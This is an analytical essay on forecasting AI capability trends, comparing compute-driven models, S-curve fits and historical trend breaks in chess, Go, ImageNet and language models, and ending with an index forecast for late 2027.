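Methods can change while the resources behind them keep growing at the same rate. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) summarises Grace's study of six fields, in which better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. If hardware provides half of the usual gain, a year without new ideas still brings half the usual progress, and a year with twice the usual number of new ideas brings only one and a half times as much.

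Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this idea into a model of METR's time horizon. A developer trains a model with a certain amount of computation, and better algorithms multiply its effect. The developer finds those algorithms by running experiments, which also take computation, and new ideas get harder to find. If computation for training and for experiments grows at the same steady rate, algorithms settle into steady growth too, and

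growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computation.

Here γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1 per cent increase in effective training computation, and λ/β is the rate at which algorithms improve relative to the growth of experiments. In the model, a new method counts only as another improvement in algorithms. OpenAI's computation and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

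Under this model, progress slows when growth in computation slows, whichever method developers use. If that growth halved, a seven-month doubling time would become fourteen months. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues expect a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 by simple extrapolation.

They checked the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a single slope between computation and time horizon explained 91 per cent of the variation left after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Both families are transformers, so the check is weak evidence that the slope would survive a change of method.

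The recent acceleration is harder to explain with the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, but 131 days since 2023. If computation were the whole explanation, it would have had to grow 1.5 times as fast in the later period. A new method can instead change how much each unit of computation achieves.

The same paper uses an estimate that 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons comes from algorithms and the rest from computation. If computation stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 285. In the model from Whitfill and colleagues, the slowdown would be worse because algorithmic progress depends on experiments that keep getting larger.

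#### Fixing the commonest failures first

Steady work can produce exponential growth in another way. A model's types of failure, ranked from most to least common, might each be 10 per cent rarer than the one before. If developers fix the seven most common remaining types with every release, the total failure rate falls each time to 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, of its previous value.

A long task has many steps, and a single failure can ruin it. If a model fails at each step with a small probability P, it completes half of the tasks that have about 0.69/P steps. Halving the failure rate doubles that length. The time horizon therefore slightly more than doubles with each release, whichever method developers use to fix the failures.

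Progress speeds up if developers fix more types of failure per release, or if one fix works for several types. To match the faster doubling that ryan_greenblatt found for 2025, developers would have needed to make 56 per cent more fixes in the same time. Reinforcement learning might have made this possible, since developers can apply it to any failure that a computer can detect.

This steady growth depends on how sharply frequency falls from the most common types of failure to the rarer ones. If the frequency of the nth most common type is instead proportional to 1/n², the failure rate that remains after many fixes is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the number of fixes. Each further fix then adds about the same amount to the time horizon, so the horizon stops doubling at regular intervals.

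### Averaging over many tests

If an index averages k equally weighted tests, a jump on one of them moves the index by 1/k of that jump. With 20 tests, a jump from 20 to 80 per cent on one adds 3 points to the index, which is about seven months of progress if the index normally rises by 5 points a year.

Programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a standard type of logic puzzle, seem to have improved in this way. In competitions their performance rose by 5 to 15 per cent a year, according to AI Impacts, but the gains on particular problems varied widely. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also combines many tests, though not as a plain average. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it can do this because it does not tie its scores to an outside unit such as human working time.

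Averaging over many tests does little to keep a trend smooth when a new method improves scores on most of them at once. ImageNet error is an average over 1,000 categories, so eliminating every error in one category would lower it by only about 0.1 percentage points. AlexNet lowered the winning error by 9.4 points, so it must have done better than the previous winner in at least 94 categories. Reasoning models also raised scores on many mathematics and programming tests at once, and the slope of the index changed.

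### Two S-curves for language models

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) use S-curves to argue that METR's exponential trend may soon flatten. They fitted two separate models to the time horizons of 15 record-setting AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025).

One curve that Ge and colleagues fit is a single sigmoid. Its growth is fastest at the inflection point, 6 June 2025, and slows afterwards. The sigmoid's typical error is about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But that comparison favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues chose its shape to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 5 minutes is larger than GPT-4's entire horizon of about 4 minutes but small relative to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, so the sigmoid mostly describes the newest models.

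The second model gives base models and reasoning a curve each:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Base and reasoning are both sigmoid functions of release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason. Multiplying them describes a hybrid in which reasoning adds more to a strong base model than to a weak one. In the fit, the base curve inflects on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026.

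Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version in which several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections are multiplied, so their growth rates on a logarithmic scale add. If two curves rise at the same rate, growth starts at twice that rate, falls to the single rate when the first curve levels off, and ends when the second does. Only another new method can keep the exponential going. On this view, METR's forecast depends on further breakthroughs.

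They say the work shows that exponential forecasts are fragile, but they accept that continued exponential growth is plausible. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". METR gives a reason to distrust any such fit. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

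### How the two fits compare with later models

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so the single curve makes a definite prediction. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's estimates for the models released around June 2025:

- o3, from April, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes.
- Grok 4, from July, had one of 1 hour 50 minutes.

If the curve passed close to these values, its ceiling was at most about 3 hours 40 minutes. Even if all the error in the fit came from Grok 4, the ceiling would be no higher than about 4 hours 20 minutes.

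Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level, with a horizon of about five hours. METR published the estimate on 19 December 2025, almost seven weeks before Ge and colleagues released their paper, but the paper's data stopped one record earlier. Even the low end of METR's range for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 5.3 hours, which is also above the ceiling.

Measurement noise could account for some of the rise. A discussion under *METR Time Horizons* notes that the horizons for 50 and 80 per cent success had stopped rising together, and suggests that noise had inflated recent 50 per cent figures. But noise would have to explain the results of two successive models, each of which is very unlikely under the single sigmoid.

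The two-curve model is harder to test, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. METR's suite at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The continued exponential growth that Newsroom America reported in November is weak evidence, because the two forecasts had diverged less than five months earlier.

The formula does limit how far horizons can rise. In June 2026 the reasoning curve was at half its ceiling and the base curve was past half, so each could at most double, and the horizon could never reach four times its June value. If the horizons of real models kept doubling every 131 days, they would pass that limit in under nine months.

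The ECI gives an indirect early test. Its best score rose by roughly nine to twelve points between Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, depending on how much of the gain came from re-estimating the index. At recent rates, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. That implies horizons grew three- to fivefold in five months, which would be most or all of the growth the model allows. The conversion is rough, and the relationship between the two measures may have changed, but the result shows no sign of a plateau.

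OpenAI's pretraining loss can be used to check whether the base curve had levelled off. The years when the loss was flat are consistent with that, but the rapid fall that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured in 2026 began more than a year after the supposed inflection point, and a sigmoid cannot speed up again after its inflection point. A lower loss need not mean an equally large gain in time horizon, but base models had evidently not stopped improving.

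These results are evidence against the dates and ceilings in the two fits more than against S-curves in general. A forecaster can know that a curve must flatten without knowing when. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, as an epidemic does when few people are left to infect, but objects to using this to rebut any forecast of further growth.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

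All five mechanisms can produce the same smooth trend, so researchers cannot tell from the trend alone which one was at work. They would need other evidence, such as the scores of methods that never held a record, tests of partial systems, or results from a fixed amount of computation.

| Mechanism | Observation that would support it | Changes of method it helps explain | Changes it explains poorly |
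|---|---|---|---|
| Successive S-curves | The old method slows before the new one takes over | Monte Carlo search to neural networks in Go, as a late handover | NNUE, since classical Stockfish was still improving |
| Records as maxima | Early tests show the new method improving below the record | Reasoning models, which reached companies at different times | AlphaGo, whose first public result was far above the record |
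| Hybrids | Removing the inherited part drops the score below the old record | NNUE, reasoning models, part of AlphaGo's strength | AlexNet |
| A common input | Old and new methods both slow when the input does | The decades-long trends in chess and Go | NNUE, which brought its gain on the same computers |
| Averaging | Scores on single tests jump at different dates while the index stays smooth | Small changes of method within the ECI | Every change in chess and Go, where the measure covers a single game |

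The evidence for chess is the most complete. NNUE raised Stockfish's rating on unchanged hardware, which rules out faster computers as the cause. The classical version had not obviously stalled, so a new S-curve starting just as the old one flattened is not a good explanation either. The remaining explanation is the hybrid design, which fits the moderate size of the gain.

None of the five explanations fits AlphaZero well. It kept almost nothing from classical engines, ran on specialised chips outside the usual growth in home computers, and appeared in public only when it could already beat Stockfish. Draws probably helped keep it near the trend line, and luck may explain the rest. AlphaZero won its match without losing a game, but it drew so many games that its lead was only 100 points.

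## What do these cases allow us to infer about the next change of method?

AlphaZero is one of ten changes of method in the records for chess, Go, images and language. Seven of them have a trend from before the change and at least one score from after it, so we can calculate how far a naive extrapolation missed. The table gives each miss in years of progress at the old trend's rate. "Ahead" means the real scores were better than the extrapolation.

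| Measure | Change of method | Effect on the line | First miss | Last miss | Strict survival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess rating | AlphaZero, 2017 | Unaffected | 0.3 behind to 0.8 ahead | No later score | Yes, roughly |
| Chess rating | NNUE, 2020 | Unaffected at first, then almost flat | 1.4 behind | 4.2 behind (2023) | Only at first |
| Go handicap | Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 | Unaffected in the long run | No reliable score | About 0 (2015) | Yes, on the slower of two lines |
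| Go rating | Neural networks, 2015 | Jump and slope change | 1.7 ahead | 8.6 ahead (2017) | No |
| ImageNet top-5 error | AlexNet, 2012 | Slope change | 4 ahead | 18 ahead (2015) | No |
| ImageNet top-5 error | ResNet, 2015 | Unaffected | 0.5 ahead | 0.4 behind (2017) | Yes |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Reasoning models, 2024 | Small jump and slope change | 0.8 ahead | 4.3 ahead (2026) | No |
| ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Vision transformers, about 2020 | Near saturation | – | – | Cannot be tested |
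| Language-model loss | Transformer, 2017 | Unknown | – | – | Cannot be tested |
| Chess rating | Full-width search, 1973 | Unknown | – | – | Cannot be tested |

The trend before ResNet is a line fitted to the logarithms of the winning errors from 2011 to 2014. It gives errors of 4.5 per cent for 2015 and 1.9 per cent for 2017, while the winners had 3.57 and 2.25 per cent. Because the line is fitted to only four points, its margin of error is nearly a factor of two in either direction by 2017, so this was an easy test to pass. ResNet is also a doubtful example of a change of method, because it is a convolutional network like the ones it replaced.

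All seven trends survived in the loose sense. Three also survived every available check in the strict sense. The chess trend passed the strict check in the year of NNUE but failed within three years. The remaining three failed because progress was faster than forecast.

Trends also break when the method stays the same, as the chess list's did in 2008 and as Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. So when a forecast misses after a change of method, the change may not be the cause.

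### Missing cases

Every method in the table set a record. Researchers tried many others that never did, and those don't affect the best-score line. Even if most new methods failed, we would still find that the trend survived, in the loose sense, in all seven cases.

The same filter operates inside companies. Issawiki asks how many designs DeepMind tried before AlphaGo, and how good the second-best one was. The published record cannot settle whether AlphaGo was a real leap, far better than anything else the company had tried, or whether playing strength rose gradually inside DeepMind over many intermediate versions and only looked like a leap to outsiders.

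A measure also has to last for several years before and after a change of method for the two trends to be compared, and many benchmarks saturate too soon. If a new method raises scores on a test from 30 to 95 per cent in a few months, researchers drop the test, and there is no later trend to compare with the earlier one. The largest accelerations are therefore the most likely to be missing from these cases.

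Choosing famous cases biases the sample in the other direction, towards breaks in trend. People have studied AlexNet and AlphaGo closely because both seemed to break a trend, and changes that attracted little attention are harder to find. AI Impacts chose its 38 technological trends partly because they looked likely to contain jumps. Twenty of them (53 per cent) had a jump of more than ten years, and AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound for similar trends. But famous changes do not always produce large jumps in the data, and penicillin produced none of ten years or more in the fall of US syphilis deaths.

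We cannot calculate the net effect of these biases. The missing failures and abandoned tests leave gaps of unknown size, and the famous cases probably make breaks look more common than they are.

### Seven rows, about three causes

Six of the seven testable changes, all except Monte Carlo tree search, depend on neural networks, and most of those six became practical when researchers began training large networks on GPUs. AlexNet brought the approach to image recognition. AlphaGo used the same kind of convolutional network to process Go positions, and DeepMind then adapted AlphaGo's successor to chess.

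The table therefore partly records the spread of one invention, deep learning, from field to field. If deep learning happened to be unusually good, it would have raised several of the trend lines, and we could infer little about the next invention even from all those rows together.

These cases can reasonably be grouped under three causes: Monte Carlo search, deep learning, and large-scale reinforcement learning for language models. Even three may be too many. Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques are mostly ways of using a predictor trained on a large body of data. If that is right, reasoning models are a better way of using the same method.

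Measuring the same change in several ways does not add cases either. METR's time horizon began to rise faster at about the same time as the Epoch index, but the post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that both accelerations could come from a shared measurement artefact, because benchmarks and models are designed in response to each other. Likewise, if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 was a later arrival of the one OpenAI had in 2024, the two companies count as one case.

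### The chance that the next change slows progress

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate from a small number of cases. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next trial at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and of the same kind, and that before any trials, every value of the unknown chance p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s events in n trials, the likelihood of each value is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s), and averaging p with these weights gives the formula above. With no trials, the formula gives one half.

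Suppose we call a change of method a slowdown if scores later fell below the old trend line by more than the line's margin of error. Only NNUE qualifies, and part of its shortfall arose because top chess engines draw most of their games. The table shows the estimate with and without NNUE, then with fewer independent cases. There is a 95 per cent chance that p is below the value in the last column.

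| How to count the cases | n | s | Chance that the next change slows the trend | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, including the chess slowdown | 7 | 1 | 2/9, or 22% | 47% |
| All seven, blaming the chess slowdown on draws | 7 | 0 | 1/9, or 11% | 31% |
| Three causes | 3 | 0 | 1/5, or 20% | 53% |
| Language models only | 1 | 0 | 1/3, or 33% | 78% |

In the three-cause row, we count deep learning as a single trial that sped progress up, because it did so in Go and image recognition. Someone who gave more weight to chess could count it as a slowdown, which would double the estimate to 40 per cent. With so few cases, the estimate depends mostly on how we classify them.

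Applying the rule to record scores has a deeper problem. A new method can overtake an old one only by improving faster, so a method that would have slowed progress usually stays below the record, and the field keeps using the old one. Changes of method would therefore seldom slow the trend when they happen, even if AI progress often stalled.

Most of the stalls in these histories came between changes of method. Go programs were stuck at a four-stone handicap for four years, and the leading chess rating hardly moved in the five years after Rybka 3. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. In each case, developers were still using an established method.

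So the more realistic danger for a trend forecast is that the current method runs out of easy gains before another is ready. We can't estimate that risk by applying Laplace's rule to changes of method.

### Smooth precursors, sudden results

Yudkowsky's case against relying on trends begins with the claim that a new system can share nearly all its components with earlier ones and still be far more capable, as he argued about AlphaGo. In a conversation with Christiano and Cotra, he says that having 95 per cent of the technology needed to build artificial, self-replicating bacteria might not provide even 10 per cent of their impact, because bacteria that almost replicate do not spread. He similarly thinks that a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of road situations is worth almost nothing economically.

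A system can go from useless to dependable in a short time while its failure rate falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that fails at 5 per cent of steps finishes the job 0.6 per cent of the time. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, it finishes 37 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 per cent, 90 per cent of the time.

The histories support Yudkowsky's argument that a jump is possible. AlexNet used a training procedure from the 1980s and was still about four years ahead of its trend line. AlphaGo was 1.7 years ahead on its first published result and much further ahead two years later. But the other four changes with a usable first result were less than a year ahead of the line, or behind it, and none of the seven was immediately ten years ahead. Yudkowsky's argument explains why jumps can happen, but we can't use it to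 estimate how often to expect them.

Chess gives some evidence against him. In the same conversation, he guessed that the chess trend would jump a little for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. Deep Blue never appeared on the Swedish list, but AlphaZero's rating was close to the existing trend line.

Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight is harder to dismiss. When Christiano measured Go progress in stones, Yudkowsky worried that someone had picked that measure afterward because it made events seem predictable. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from before AlphaGo. That is a good defense of the graph, but the size of the break still depended on the analyst's choices. During the conversation, Christiano raised his estimate of how far ahead AlphaGo's successor was from about five or six years to about ten,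 after switching from stones to Elo points and correcting his starting point. The only real protection against hindsight is to fix the measure and the trend line in advance.

### Do crowded fields move smoothly?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects more continuity. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to make than the real thing, so somebody will usually make it first. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the idea with British GDP, which looks like a smooth exponential even through the Industrial Revolution.

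Competition strengthens the argument, because teams in a crowded field quickly find the large improvements that take little work, leaving mostly small ones. Suppose each team has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular overlooked idea in any year. A single team would take 20 years on average, but with 40 independent teams there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one finds it within a year. In Christiano's account, large jumps come from "innovations" that few people were working on. These usually start out too weak to matter much, and by the time they are important, they have grown into industries with many competitors.

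The jumps in the four histories fit this fairly well. Go had small teams and little investment, and DeepMind took a large lead when it arrived. Chess programmers had competed for decades when AlphaZero appeared, and its performance was close to the trend line. Language models have attracted more money and people than either game, and the first reasoning models were less than a year ahead of the trend.

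It is hard to decide where a field begins and ends. Few people worked on computer Go in 2014, but many worked on deep learning, which is where AlphaGo's networks came from. Someone who believes progress is continuous can therefore explain any jump after the fact by defining the field so narrowly that few people worked in it.

The argument also addresses only jumps, while a forecaster needs the slope to hold too. Competition doesn't guarantee a constant rate of progress, because every competitor can adopt a better method when it appears, and the whole field then speeds up together. Reasoning models spread this way. They caused a jump of 4.7 points on the Epoch index, but two years later the best score was 28 points above the old trend line. So extrapolating the old trend could fail badly even if Christiano is right about continuity.

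AI Impacts found a pattern in older technologies that partly supports him. It separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day. Thirteen of the 16 trends in product features had a jump worth more than ten years of progress, compared with two of the six trends in measures closer to purpose. None of those six had a jump worth a century of progress. People compete hardest on what they want, which may leave fewer large gains for a newcomer. But the sample is small, and AI Impacts did not choose it at random.

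Whether nuclear weapons broke sharply from past trends depends on the measure. AI Impacts puts them about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. It found no clear break in explosive energy per dollar, though the evidence is weak. These findings fit both Christiano's view that the bomb is close to the most extreme case in history and Yudkowsky's reply that a determined person can find a graph on which even the bomb looks like business as usual.

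#### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky did write down one prediction in advance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano records that he gave AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's forecast would have been twice as good as Christiano's, which Christiano counted as one "bit" of credit. If none did, Christiano's would have been only about 1.1 times as good as Yudkowsky's (0.92/0.84). An AI reached gold standard in 2025, and Christiano conceded.

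The result counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but it has little bearing on trend lines. Christiano had written beforehand that theorem proving had almost no trend to extend and had received too little investment to test his view of crowded fields. But he also said a win would raise his estimate of the chance of a very abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI systems could already solve problems of easy to medium difficulty, that five of that year's six problems were of that kind, and that the gold mainly reflected better reliability.

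### Trends that depend on their inputs

Miles Brundage argues that we can't properly judge whether a trend held or broke without saying what effort, data and hardware went into it. Extrapolating performance over time assumes that these inputs will keep growing as they did before. A forecaster who knew that DeepMind had given Go a large team and a cluster of machines should have raised their forecast. Brundage wanted people to publish regular forecasts with a separate range for each level of effort, data and hardware, so that everyone could tell afterwards whether progress came from the method or the resources.

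This is good advice where one input accounts for most of the progress, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* found computation did for language models up to 2023. If spending on computation were about to flatten, a forecaster should expect slower progress whatever method came next.

But adjusting for inputs would not have made the failed forecasts accurate. Extra hardware accounted for only about one of the 5.3 ranks by which AlphaGo led its best rival. In 2024, language-model developers changed how they used their computation as well as how much they had, and a forecast based only on total computation would have missed the change in how it was used.

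The effects of methods and inputs are also hard to separate. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that efficiency gains from new algorithms grow as models use more computation. Suppose a method makes training twice as efficient at today's scale and five times as efficient at ten times that scale. A company that adopts the method and scales up tenfold ends with 50 times as much effective computation. If it scales up first, the method seems to have contributed a factor of five and scale a factor of ten. If it adopts the method first, the method seems to have contributed a factor of two and scale a factor of 25. Both accounts are correct, so such a method has no single "input-adjusted" trend.

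Brundage's approach also requires predicting the inputs. Company budgets and chip orders may be easier to predict than inventions over a year or two, but probably not over a decade.

### How far do games and one image contest generalise?

Go programs and the ImageNet entrants each had one task, whereas a general AI model has to write, calculate, plan and use software. A single clever idea can transform performance at one task but seldom at hundreds, so perhaps we can infer nothing about general models from the games. Issawiki attributes a version of this objection to the economist Robin Hanson, who sees Go as a narrow technology, unlike a city or a country, which must do well at many tasks.

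If the objection is right, broad measures should jump less than narrow ones, and they do seem to. Eight trends in AI Impacts' collection are of the rarer kinds, which include measures of whole industries and societies, and only one of the eight jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. The Epoch index rose more smoothly through its change of method than the Go ratings did.

That reasoning makes a sudden leap in general ability less likely, but it does not make the existing trend more reliable. The only change we can test in general-purpose models more than doubled the rate of progress on a broad index. If we exclude the games, that is our only case, and the resulting Laplace estimate of one in three depends almost entirely on the rule's starting assumption.

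General models are also harder to score. A chess rating is based on game results, so its meaning does not depend on which tests researchers chose to include. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares an index of AI ability to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. Games are better measured, which is a reason to keep them in the table, but they deserve less weight because they are less relevant to general AI.

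### A forecast for the end of 2027

The histories suggest a modest way to forecast:

1. Choose the measure, its version and the period for fitting the line before making the forecast, and write them down.
2. Extend the current line and use it as the central case.
3. Add the line's own margin of error.
4. Widen the range to allow for a change of pace, using the misses in past cases.
5. Extend the upper side further than the lower one, because three of the four lines that failed after a change of method forecast too little progress.
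6. Fit a new line once a new method has produced at least two records.

The current trend line should be the central case because most years bring no change of method. The chess list, the Go results, the ImageNet contest and the language-model scores add up to about 86 years of records. Eight of the ten changes fall within those records. The other two are full-width search, which came before the chess list began, and vision transformers, which came after the ImageNet contest ended. Eight changes in 86 years is about one every eleven years, which implies a chance of about 10 per cent of a change in the 13 months to the end of 2027. Language models alone have had two changes in about 14 years, which implies 14 per cent. These figures may be too high, since the four records are of interest partly because they contain changes, or too low, since far more people now work on AI.

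Epoch AI's line for reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index is one example. Fitted to data from September 2026, it reaches 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90 per cent range of 166 to 176. Extended at 14.2 points a year, it reaches 184 at the end of 2027. If the edges of the range keep moving at their late-2026 pace, the range will then be about 179 to 193.

The table adds what would happen if the pace changed. The first and fourth rows start from the line's value in early December 2026.

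| Assumption | Index at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Progress falls to the old rate of 6.4 points a year | 176 |
| The current line continues | 184 |
| A new method arrives in mid-2027 and adds as many index points as reasoning models did | 193 |
| Progress becomes 1.9 times as fast | 198 |
| A new method arrives in mid-2027 and adds as many years of progress as reasoning models did | 203 |

The figure of 1.9 is METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's benchmark progress has accelerated since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes the cause as uncertain. Applying the figure to the whole frontier is a deliberately high assumption, because the current trend line already includes some of Anthropic's faster progress.

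The rows for 193 and 203 describe the same event in different units. Reasoning models brought a jump of 4.7 points and an extra 7.8 points a year. At the earlier, slower pace, the jump equalled nine months of progress, and the new rate was 2.2 times the old one. Today's trend is steeper, so repeating those proportions would add twice as much as repeating the gains in points. We cannot tell from one case which of the two to expect.

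A sensible forecast would therefore be 184, with a range from about 176 to 203, which extends more than twice as far above the forecast as below it. The ends of the range are a judgement and have no exact probability. For anyone using the newer version of the index, 187 would be a fair central figure, because scores on that version may be about three points higher throughout and Claude Fable 5.2 was already somewhat above the line in November.

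The lower end of the range allows for the reinforcement-learning catch-up ending. *METR Time Horizons* sketched such a slowdown for METR's measure, with the doubling time lengthening from 3.5 months back to seven by the end of 2026. The four-month doubling time reported that November shows little sign of it. A complete stall, like the one in Go, would leave the index lower still, at the record when progress stopped.

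The result could also exceed the upper end of the range. One year after AlexNet, the best ImageNet error was about seven years ahead of its earlier trend. If the Epoch index were also seven years ahead of its trend, it would be above 280. A range wide enough to include that would be useless for planning, so a forecaster has to accept being badly wrong if the next method is as good as AlexNet's was.

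Step six matters more than the exact width of the range. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave seven months as the headline doubling time but noted that growth may have accelerated since 2024. A forecaster who allowed for that acceleration would have come closer to the 2026 results than one who waited for proof.

### Dates, missing abilities and safety

We cannot predict from any of this when the next change will come. A 10 per cent chance of a change in 13 months is compatible with a new method arriving next month or in 20 years. Analysts struggle to date a change even afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in Epoch's index to April 2024, while Epoch's later study divides the record at the first reasoning models, in September 2024.

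We also could not infer from an index score of 184 which jobs a model could do. The index covers the abilities that benchmarks test, and the speed-up since 2024 is best documented in mathematics and programming. The two models with the highest scores in November 2026 still fell short of the standard Hong applied to real work at Epoch AI. We cannot predict when models will meet that standard by extending the trend line, because nobody has measured how performance on that work changes as the index rises.

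Safety needs separate evidence for a similar reason. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect pretraining loss, for instance, but Kaplan points out that models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless in this later stage. Two models with equal losses can therefore behave very differently. Pachocki's proposal, which Kaplan discusses, takes this into account by having a company stop at an agreed level of loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models has reached a separate milestone.

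A new method can also bring new hazards while the score stays on trend. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Neural networks raised Go programs' ratings above those of the best human players, but also gave the programs a blind spot that a strong amateur could learn to exploit. Researchers found it years later by attacking the programs.
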